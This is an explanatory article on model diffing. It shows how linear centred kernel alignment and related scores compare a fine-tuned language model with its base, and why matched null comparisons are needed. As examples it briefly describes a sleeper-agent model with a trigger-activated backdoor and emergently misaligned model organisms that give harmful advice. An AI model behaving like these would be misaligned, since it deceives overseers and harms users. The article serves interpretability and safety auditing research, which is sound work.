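# Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base by representation similarity, and the null comparisons this requires

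## What is compared when a fine-tuned model is set against its base?

Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changed inside a language model. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a working model, called the base, and trains it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, producing a second model that behaves differently in some respect. To see what the extra training did, a researcher can run both models on the same texts and compare their activations, the numbers each model computes on the way to its output. A representation similarity score summarises how alike the two sets of activations are in a single number. For this, researchers mostly use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its standard form ranges from 0 to 1.

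The term "model diffing" has more than one meaning. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, use it for comparing any two language models through their internal representations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use it for finding differences in behaviour. A fine-tuned model and its base are easier to compare than most pairs, because one was trained from the other.

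### Origin and purpose

An early public use of the phrase "model diffing" is in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a post by the researcher Evan Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Olah then led OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpretability, the attempt to understand what goes on inside neural networks. Model diffing was one of the team's research directions: a systematic way to compare models and describe their differences in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger suggested that an overseer could use it to follow how a model changes during training.

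The same post describes an "auditing game" that the team used to measure its progress. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher gets only the modified network and has to identify the modification with interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

The phrase "model diffing" spread with Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic. They credit the Clarity team with first stating the problem, in 2018, and compare it to reviewing software. Programmers review an update by reading the "diff", the list of lines that changed, and a safety reviewer might likewise look only at how a model differs from one already in use. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026)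 adds that ordinary testing falls short because people write the tests, so the tests cover only the risks somebody has thought of.

All this is useful only if fine-tuning changes little. Lindsey and colleagues cite several results suggesting that fine-tuned models still use many of their base model's mechanisms, and their own experiment also suggests this. They compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using a dictionary of one million learned features (directions in activation space, each ideally representing one concept). Between four and five thousand features were exclusive to each model. They call the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of those exclusive features.

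### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then keeps a list of $d$ numbers for each token. This running list is the residual stream. The model passes it through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, and leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

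$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms each token's numbers separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at layer 20 contains the contributions of all earlier layers. If fine-tuning changed layer 5, the activations at layer 20 will usually differ too, even if training never changed layer 20's weights.

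Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. At a given token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and takes a weighted sum of short vectors computed from them. The result, $z$, has $d_{\text{head}}$ entries, usually far fewer than $d$. A matrix called the output projection, $W_O$, then turns it into a vector of full length, and the model adds that vector to the residual stream:

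$$a = W_O z$$

"Head output" can mean either the raw output $z$ or the projected output $a$, so one has to specify which is meant. Fine-tuning can change $a$ without changing $z$, by changing $W_O$.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and model organisms

Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is cheaper. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices:

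$$W' = W + sBA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scaling factor, $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank of the update. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns has four million entries, while a rank-32 update to it takes only 128,000. The update can respond to at most 32 independent directions in its input and can change its output along at most 32. Later layers, though, can turn this narrow change into changes of many kinds.

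A model organism, or organism for short, is a model that researchers fine-tune to show a known behaviour so that they can study it. Much as with the modified network in the auditing game, somebody knows what training added and can check whether a diffing method finds it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, evaluated their method on ten organisms, including models with synthetic false facts and models for a taboo-word guessing task.

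Many of the organisms in current diffing work show emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it with a model trained on insecure code, and Turner and colleagues extended it to bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. In a typical set-up, Haseeb and Tahir (2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*) built three organisms from Turner's datasets. They trained a rank-32 variant of LoRA on the attention and MLP matrices, for 397 updates on the medical data and 337 on each of the others. They gave each organism 168 prompts from outside the training domains, eight times each, and had a judge model score the answers for alignment and coherence. The medical organism's answers were coherent but badly misaligned 26.8% of the time, the financial one's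 34.5% and the sports one's 27.3%. A fourth model, trained on harmless medical advice, served as a control.

Their base was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. In diffing, the base is whichever checkpoint (saved copy of a model) the fine-tune started from, although much of the literature uses "base model" to mean a model trained only on raw text. Comparing an organism with an earlier checkpoint would mix the effect of the harmful data with the effects of the earlier instruction training.

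### The activation matrix

To compare two models at one site, say the residual stream after layer 23 or the output of a single head, a researcher picks $n$ inputs and runs them through the base. Each input yields $d$ numbers at that site. (For a raw head output the row has $d_{\text{head}}$ entries instead.) Stacked as rows, they form the activation matrix $X$, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. The same inputs in the same order, run through the fine-tuned model, give a second matrix $Y$ of the same shape. With three inputs, $d = 2$ and invented numbers:

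| Input | Row of $X$ (base) | Row of $Y$ (fine-tune) | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I treat a burn? | (2.0, 1.0) | (2.5, 0.2) | (0.5, −0.8) |
| Is my savings plan sound? | (0.4, 1.5) | (0.6, 1.1) | (0.2, −0.4) |
| Name a river in Peru. | (−1.0, 0.3) | (−1.0, 0.4) | (0.0, 0.1) |

The last column, the fine-tune's activation minus the base's on the same input, is the displacement.

An input has many tokens, so researchers have to decide what counts as its row. Haseeb and Tahir used two methods in one study. For one step they averaged over all the tokens of an answer, and for another they took only the last token of the prompt. A third option is to give every token its own row. This makes $n$ large quickly, but tokens from one text resemble each other, so a thousand rows from ten texts carry much less independent information than a thousand rows from a thousand texts.

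Both models also have to process identical text. If each wrote its own answer, row 1 of $X$ and row 1 of $Y$ would belong to different sentences, and the comparison would mix the change in the model with the change in the wording. The usual remedy is to feed both models the same fixed answer. In Haseeb and Tahir's benchmark, the medical organism generated all the fixed answers, which they note may bias the comparison.

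### Shared and unshared coordinates

Subtracting one row from another, as in the table, assumes that column 1 means the same thing in both models. This assumption fails for two models trained separately from different random starting weights. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in a transformer singles out the individual axes of the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have a model that does the same computation with different numbers in every column. Nothing makes two independent training runs settle on the same rotation.

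A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base, so $X$ and $Y$ are identical before the first training update. Training then moves $Y$ away from $X$ in small steps. Anthropic likens comparing a fine-tuned model with its base to reviewing a new edition of an encyclopedia, where an editor needs only a change tracker, and comparing unrelated models to reviewing an edition in another language.

The two models start in the same coordinates but may not stay in them. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues warn in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* that a whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning, a kind of drift that reflects no important difference between the models. In the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison, almost all the features common to both models pointed in nearly the same direction, though for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. A few hundred LoRA updates presumably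 cause less drift than the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, but this needs checking for each organism.

Similarity scores such as CKA avoid the question by comparing how each model arranges the inputs relative to one another, for example whether the burn question lies closer to the savings question than to the river in Peru. A rotation doesn't change that arrangement. Lindsey and colleagues trace this old idea to Laakso and Cottrell, who proposed turning each network's representation into a set of distances between data points. For a fine-tuned model and its base, this robustness has a drawback, because the score also discards any information the shared coordinates could have provided.

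Other families of method use the same pair of models differently:

- Activation differences: the researcher computes displacements and tries to interpret them, as in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which tests whether a system trained to put activations into words can do the same for differences between them.
- Crosscoders learn one dictionary of features for both models at once and show which features only one of the two uses.
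- Patching copies an activation from one model into the other and measures what that does to the later computation or the output.
- Output comparison leaves the inside alone, as in *Diff Mining* (2026), which looks for the tokens whose scores as the next token rose most after fine-tuning.

### Three claims and what each must beat

A difference between $X$ and $Y$ can support three quite different claims, and papers slide easily from one to the next.

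The weakest claim is that the model changed at a particular layer or head. This is nearly always true, because training that updates the attention and MLP matrices shifts representations at least slightly almost everywhere. The claim therefore needs only a check that the difference exceeds numerical noise.

A researcher may instead claim that the model changed more at a given layer than it would have under ordinary fine-tuning. Any training shifts activations. If training on harmless medical advice shifts the activations at layer 23 as far as training on harmful advice does, the size of the shift is not evidence of an effect specific to harmful advice.

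The most ambitious claim is that several organisms changed in the same way. This claim is about how the changes relate to each other, and the common base makes it harder to establish because organisms made from one base already resemble each other before fine-tuning.

Testing the two stronger claims requires a null, which is the distribution a score would have if the claimed effect were absent. Suppose an examiner suspects three pupils of copying because they share many wrong answers. Any three pupils in the class would look guilty next to answer sheets filled in at random, because they all had the same teacher and textbook. She can instead compare the suspects with other groups of three from the class who had similar marks but sat the exam in separate rooms from one another. These groups form a matched null, because they share everything with the suspects except the chance to copy. For organisms,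 a matched null keeps the base, the training recipe, the layer and the amount of change, and removes only the property that the researcher is claiming.

Bricken and colleagues found that they needed a null comparison when they studied a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever a deployment tag appears in its prompt. They looked for the features that rotated most when they introduced the agent and its data. Of 169 such features, 12% were related to the planted behaviour, against 4% of a random sample. But when they replaced the agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the data, the share was 17%, so much of the signal came from the data and would have appeared without a sleeper agent. The two models did differ in a further test, where amplifying the agent's features produced the planted behaviour but amplifying the ordinary model's features did not.

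The same mistake is easy to make in claims about several organisms. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads in each of their three organisms by how far patching each head into the base moved the base towards that organism's misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three organisms. An overlap that large would occur less than once in sixty billion tries if the top fives were random draws, but they are not. All the top-ranked heads are in the six layers just before the layer where the effect was measured, and some heads in the base may respond strongly to any fine-tuning. A matched null would apply the same ranking to several harmless fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by the same recipe for just as long, and count how many heads recur across their top fives.

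## How does centred kernel alignment turn two sets of activations into one score?

A null distribution is a distribution of scores, so a researcher has to settle on a score first. For whole activation matrices the usual choice is linear CKA. For each model separately, it builds a table of how similar the inputs are to one another, and it then measures how well the two tables agree. Four inputs and two dimensions are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. In the example below, fine-tuning has doubled the first coordinate of every activation and left the second alone:

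$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \ (\text{base}), \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \ (\text{fine-tune})$$

### Comparing inputs within each model

CKA starts with the dot product of every pair of rows in the same matrix. The dot product multiplies two rows entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the rows point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. The resulting table is a Gram matrix:

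$$K = XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 & 0 & 0 \\ -4 & 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The activations for inputs 1 and 2 have a dot product of −1 in the base and −4 in the fine-tune, where they still point in opposite directions but are each twice as long. The entries for inputs 3 and 4 are the same in both tables.

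A Gram matrix has one row and one column per input, however wide the layer is, and no entries for individual dimensions. Neuroscientists already used tables of this kind to compare brain regions, where nobody can pair up individual neurons.

Other functions can replace the dot product in filling the table, as long as they equal a dot product taken after some transformation of the activations. Such functions are called kernels, hence the name "kernel alignment". Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They tried the plain dot product (the linear kernel) and a Gaussian kernel, whose width sets how much small distances count relative to large ones. The two gave similar results in most of their experiments, so they used the linear kernel by default, and nearly everyone since has done the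 same.

### Removing the mean

Activations rarely average to zero. Suppose every row consists of the same large vector plus a small part that depends on the input. The dot products then mostly measure the large vector, and all inputs look alike. CKA therefore subtracts from each column its average over the inputs. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, show that one can get the same result from the Gram matrix by multiplying it on both sides by a centring matrix $H$:

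$$\bar K = HKH, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $n$ ones. In the example, every column already averages to zero, so centring changes nothing.

An older score, the kernel alignment that Cristianini and colleagues introduced in 2001, omits centring. For example, two models with one dimension each might have activations (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) on the four inputs. The two patterns are uncorrelated, so the alignment is 0. Adding 10 to every activation in both models raises the uncentred alignment to 0.99 but leaves the centred one at 0. In the doubling example, the same change raises the uncentred score from 0.86 to 0.999. This matters for model diffing because a fine-tune inherits its base's mean activation and may keep most of it, so an uncentred score between the two can be close to 1 for that reason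 alone.

A mean that appears in only one of the tables lowers the uncentred score. Cortes and colleagues give an example with one class of points at (−1, 0) and another at (1, 0). The first kernel is the dot product of two points plus 1, and the second is the product of their class labels, which are −1 or +1. The first kernel separates the classes perfectly, and the centred alignment is 1 whatever the proportions of the classes. The uncentred alignment depends on the proportions and is only 0.71 when the classes are equally large. On real data, they correlated each kernel's alignment with its accuracy. The correlation was at least 0.94 on all five datasets for centred alignment, but for uncentred alignment it was at least 0.86 on four of them and −0.45 on the fifth.

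### From two tables to one number

To compare the centred tables, CKA multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing this sum by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example, the four entries for inputs 1 and 2 contribute 4 each, and the four for inputs 3 and 4 contribute 1 each. These sum to 20, so HSIC is 20/9, or about 2.2.

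Gretton and colleagues proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. For some kernels, a true value of zero implies independence, but for the linear kernel it implies only that no feature of one model is linearly correlated with any feature of the other.

An HSIC of 2.2 is hard to interpret by itself, since doubling all of one model's activations would quadruple it. CKA removes this dependence on scale. It takes the HSIC of each table with itself, multiplies the two values and divides by the square root of the product. The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel, which leaves

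$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

The squared entries of $K$ add up to 8 and those of $L$ to 68, so the score is $20/(\sqrt{8}\cdot\sqrt{68})$, about 0.86.

If the entries of each centred Gram matrix are written out as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) similarly describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between two Gram matrices. A CKA score of 0.86 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees.

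Anyone comparing three or more models may prefer to report the angle itself, because angles obey the triangle inequality. The angle between models A and C is never larger than the angle between A and B plus the angle between B and C. One minus the cosine can violate this inequality. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) reports such violations for a related family of scores, when one converts similarities to distances with a linear formula instead of taking the angle. In one collection of networks, 17 of 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation, as were about a tenth of 100,000 sampled pairs in another.

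### The same score from features

Kornblith and colleagues also give a second route to the same number. The sum over pairs of inputs equals a sum over pairs of features:

$$\sum_{i,j} (XX^\top)_{ij}\,(YY^\top)_{ij} = \|X^\top Y\|_F^2$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ have zero mean, linear CKA is therefore

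$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

In the example, all three products are diagonal matrices. $X^\top X$ has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, $Y^\top Y$ has 8 and 2, and $X^\top Y$ has 4 and 2. The numerator is $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$, the norms in the denominator are $\sqrt{8}$ and $\sqrt{68}$, and the score is again 0.86. Standard CKA can't be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares, and it can't exceed 1, because it is a cosine.

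The Gram form needs tables of $n \times n$ entries for $n$ inputs, and the feature form needs tables of $d \times d$ entries for $d$ dimensions. The Gram form therefore takes less memory when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. With 200 prompts and 4,000 dimensions, a Gram matrix has 40,000 entries and a feature table has 16 million. For an attention head with 128 dimensions compared on 100,000 tokens, the feature table has about 16,000 entries, while the Gram matrix has ten billion and might not fit in memory.

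The feature form of linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier proposed in 1976, and is also equivalent to Tucker's congruence coefficient of 1951. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) gives linear CKA and the RV coefficient a single definition. Results about the RV coefficient therefore apply to linear CKA too, including its upward bias when there are few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) draw attention to this bias in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

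### What leaves the score unchanged

Suppose fine-tuning had rotated the base's activations by a quarter turn instead of doubling a coordinate. The four rows would become (0, 1), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Every activation changes, but the dot product between any two inputs' activations stays the same, so the Gram matrix doesn't change and CKA is exactly 1.

This holds for every rotation and reflection, in any number of dimensions. If $Y = XR$ and $R$ is orthogonal, meaning that $RR^\top = I$, then

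$$YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

Reordering the columns is a special case of an orthogonal transformation, so it doesn't change the score. Multiplying all of a model's activations by the same positive number doesn't change it either, because of the normalisation, and nor does adding the same vector to every row, because of the centring. This last invariance is easy to overlook in model diffing. If fine-tuning only shifted every activation by the same vector, the CKA score between the base and fine-tuned models would still be 1, the same as for identical activations.

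Stretching one direction more than another does change the score, which is why the example scored 0.86. The doubled coordinate carries the same information as before but accounts for more of the variance. Copying a coordinate has the same effect. A model that stored the base's first coordinate four times would have the Gram matrix $L$ and would also score 0.86 against the base. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the general point that scaling or duplicating features changes their weight in the score, so two representations can be equivalent in a weaker sense and still have a linear CKA below 1.

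### The case against canonical correlation

Before 2019, researchers who compared networks mostly used canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted combination of $X$'s columns and a weighted combination of $Y$'s columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to the activations doesn't change the score, because the same combinations can still be formed.

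Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity score should stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the activations. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, one can transform the activations by any invertible matrix $A$, put $A^{-1}$ into the weights, and get the same network output. They proposed SVCCA, a variant of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that first drops the directions with little variance, because plain CCA is sensitive to noise in them.

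Kornblith and colleagues argued against similarity scores that ignore every invertible linear map. One of their two reasons is that these scores fail when there are at least as many dimensions as prompts. With 500 prompts and 2,000 dimensions, for example, an invertible linear map can turn any activation matrix whose rows are linearly independent into any other such matrix. A score that ignores these maps must give all of these matrices the same value, so it can't distinguish similar activations from unrelated ones. This problem is common in language model comparisons that use one row per prompt.

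Their other reason is that training is sensitive to scale. In simple cases, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar large principal components, the directions that carry most of the variance. A score that ignores scale gives the same value whether two networks agree only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

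A score that is unchanged by rotations and by a separate rescaling of each feature is also unchanged by every invertible linear map, because every invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a rescaling of the axes and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). Such a score therefore has the same problem as CCA.

The formulas show how close the two scores otherwise are. Let $u_i$ be the principal patterns of $X$ across the inputs, with $\lambda_i$ measuring how much variance each carries, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for $Y$. For two matrices of equal width $d$:

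$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}$$

CKA is CCA with each pair of patterns weighted by the variance it carries, so a change in a low-variance direction hardly changes the score. In the doubling example, the patterns are identical in both models, so CCA gives 1. CKA weights them by 2 and 2 in the base and by 8 and 2 in the fine-tuned model, and gives 0.86.

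#### Matching layers across random seeds

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for choosing between the scores. Several networks with the same architecture are trained from different random starting weights, and each layer of one network is matched to the most similar layer of another. With a good score, the match should usually be the layer at the same depth.

The test used ten small convolutional networks, each with ten layers, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time. The two versions of CCA scored 1.4% and 10.6%, the two versions of SVCCA 9.9% and 15.1%, and linear regression from one layer to the other 45.4%. Linear HSIC, which is CKA without the final division that normalises the score, reached only 22.2%, so much of CKA's accuracy depends on that division.

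These results did much to establish CKA, but the same paper's appendix reports more mixed results on models closer to language models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens, and every score passed. With activations taken right after the attention or feed-forward computation, the better version of CCA identified the right sublayer 95.3% of the time and linear CKA 86.0%. After the addition to the residual stream, the figures were 95.2% and 73.6%. Linear CKA did better than CCA at only one of the four points they tested within each sublayer, where CCA can't detect consistent differences in scale between the attention and feed-forward parts. The large number of tokens probably helped CCA, because the counting argument against it applies only when inputs are scarce.

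The check also tests whether a score can match corresponding layers, which are already known for a fine-tune. Layer 23 of the fine-tuned model corresponds to layer 23 of its base. A score may be excellent at matching layers between separately trained models and still be poor at detecting what a few hundred training updates changed. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a score should focus on.

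### Other ways to compare the same matrices

CKA and CCA are two choices among many, and most of the others differ mainly in what they ignore.

The Procrustes distance is the Euclidean distance that remains after one set of activations is rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) notes that this distance depends on overall scale, while an angular version does not. Procrustes and CKA both use the singular values of $X^\top Y$ (4 and 2 in the doubling example). Procrustes adds them up, and CKA adds up their squares, which gives the largest ones more influence.

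Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also builds a table of similarities or distances between inputs for each model. It then takes the entries below the diagonal of each table and compares the two lists, often by correlation. As *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, any transformation that leaves the table unchanged also leaves the final score unchanged, so the effect of a transformation depends on how the researcher fills the table. Rotating the activations does not change the Euclidean distances between rows, but it can change the correlations between them, because a correlation subtracts each row's average over the features, and that average depends on the choice of axes. With suitable centring, RSA becomes equivalent to CKA.

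Mutual nearest neighbours discards much more information than CKA. For each input, the researcher lists the $k$ closest other inputs in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) contrasts local measures like this one, based on which inputs are near each other, with global ones such as CKA. *RL's Razor* (2025) defines both CKA and a hybrid, CKNNA, which computes the CKA sums only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models.

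Plain cosine directly compares the base's and the fine-tune's activations on each input, then averages over the inputs. It is the only measure here that requires both models to use the same coordinates.

The table gives each measure's score for the doubled coordinate and for the quarter turn. Every score is a similarity, with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | What it ignores | Coordinate doubled | Quarter turn |
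|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale, a constant shift | 0.86 | 1 |
| CCA, SVCCA | Any invertible linear map (SVCCA: only if it keeps the same directions), a constant shift | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes, angular version on centred data | Rotation, reflection, overall scale, a constant shift | 0.95 | 1 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances and correlation | Rotation, reflection, overall scale, a constant shift | 0.53 | 1 |
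| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 2$ | Any change that leaves each input's neighbours the same | 0.75 | 1 |
| Plain cosine, row by row | The length of each activation | 1 | 0 |

The scores in the first column range from 0.53 to 1 for the same change. CKA, Procrustes and this version of RSA disagree even though they ignore the same transformations. A score such as 0.86 therefore doesn't mean "86% similar", and you can't compare it with a score from another measure. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study another variant, the distance between the two centred tables, for its statistical advantages.

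### Is rotation invariance wanted when the coordinates are shared?

Networks trained from different random starts each have their own coordinates, so a row-by-row cosine between them would be meaningless, and a useful score has to ignore rotations or something like them. In *Unraveling Syntax*, for example, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers on artificial grammars from 30 random starts and averaged linear CKA over all 435 pairs. For a two-layer model's attention outputs, the average was 0.25 when training used the full grammar throughout and 0.30 when it began with 20 epochs on one part of the grammar. For the MLP outputs, it fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

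A fine-tuned model starts in its base's coordinates, so a comparison of the two doesn't have to ignore rotations, but it is reasonable to do so. If later weights undo a rotation, the output stays the same, and a score sensitive to such drift, which Bricken and colleagues warn of, would flag a difference that has no effect on the output. Rotation also makes no difference to a newly trained linear readout, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) relates the Procrustes distance, which also ignores rotations, to how much the results of such readouts differ on average. CKA's invariances are therefore about right for measuring similarity in what information the activations contain and how accessible it is.

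Rotating the activations can change the model's behaviour because later layers read particular directions in the residual stream. Suppose the first coordinate in the example tracks whether a request is harmful and the second tracks whether it concerns money. After a quarter turn, a later layer that uses the first coordinate to detect harm would receive information about money instead. Unless training also changed that layer to match, the model would behave very differently, but CKA would still be exactly 1. A probe or a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to the activations to change behaviour) carried over from the base would also no longer match the rotated activations.

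Later layers could compensate for a rotation of the whole residual stream during a long run of full fine-tuning, but this is much harder with LoRA. Every later matrix that reads the stream would have to change along nearly all of its input directions, and a rank-32 update can change it along only 32. A small model organism trained with LoRA could therefore compensate for a rotation of a few directions but not a general one. This makes the harmless drift that rotation invariance protects against least likely in the models that most emergent-misalignment studies use.

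A further objection to centred kernel alignment is that it ignores rotations even where individual coordinates have meaning. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units changes what the layer computes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a metric for such cases that matches individual units across the two networks and is therefore sensitive to rotations. The objection is weak for the residual stream, where no single axis matters.

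On balance, CKA alone discards too much information when the only models being compared are a base and its fine-tune. The simplest alternative is the Euclidean distance $\|X - Y\|_F$, which measures the total size of the displacements between the two models' activations. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) calls this measure naïve, but that criticism applies to unrelated models, not to a base and its fine-tune.

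The two approaches can also be combined. A researcher can compute the squared distance between $X$ and $Y$, then compute it again after applying the best-fitting rotation. For the doubled coordinate, the squared distance is 2 both times, so none of the change is rotation. For the quarter turn, it falls from 8 to 0, so rotation accounts for the whole change. With fewer inputs than dimensions, though, some rotation will fit well by chance, so the researcher should fit the rotation on one half of the inputs and measure the distance on the other.

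## Why can unrelated activations score high?

Linear CKA fits no rotation, but its standard form also gives high scores to unrelated activations when there are few inputs relative to dimensions. On 150 prompts, two independent sets of random noise in 2,048 dimensions score about 0.93.

Unrelated activations can score high because of the diagonals of the two Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input's activation with itself, so it is always positive. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so their off-diagonal entries are small by comparison. In the extreme case, each model's activations are all exactly orthogonal to one another and have the same length. Both Gram matrices are then multiples of the identity matrix, and CKA is exactly 1, even though the only structure the models share is that each prompt resembles itself and no other.

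### The expected score of noise

We can use the feature form of CKA to calculate how high noise will score. Let $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows and $d$ columns of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Such data is isotropic, meaning it varies equally in every direction. We treat the mean of zero as known and skip the centring to keep the algebra short.

Each entry of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers. The entry averages zero, but its square averages $n$, and CKA adds up squares. There are $d^2$ entries, so

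$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 = n d^2$$

Gröger and colleagues prove the equivalent result for centred data. In $X^\top X$, the $d(d-1)$ off-diagonal entries also have squares that average $n$. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries is a sum of $n$ squared numbers, and its square averages $n^2 + 2n$. Together,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X^\top X\|_F^2 = d(d-1)n + d(n^2+2n) = nd\,(d+n+1)$$

The same holds for $Y^\top Y$, and dividing gives

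$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd\,(d+n+1)} = \frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

This last step approximates the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages, which is accurate for large matrices. Subtracting the sample means changes the result only slightly, to $d/(d+n)$. If the two matrices have different widths, the expected score is the square root of the product of the values for each width. Murphy and colleagues take this general formula from work by Smilde and colleagues on the RV coefficient.

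| Isotropic noise | 150 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head with 128 dimensions | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.013 |
| Layer with 2,048 dimensions | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Adding inputs lowers these scores slowly. To bring noise below 0.05, the head needs about 2,400 inputs and the layer about 39,000.

### Uneven variance

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the effective dimension is

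$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For normally distributed data, repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives the same formula with $\gamma$ in place of $d$:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+n+1}$$

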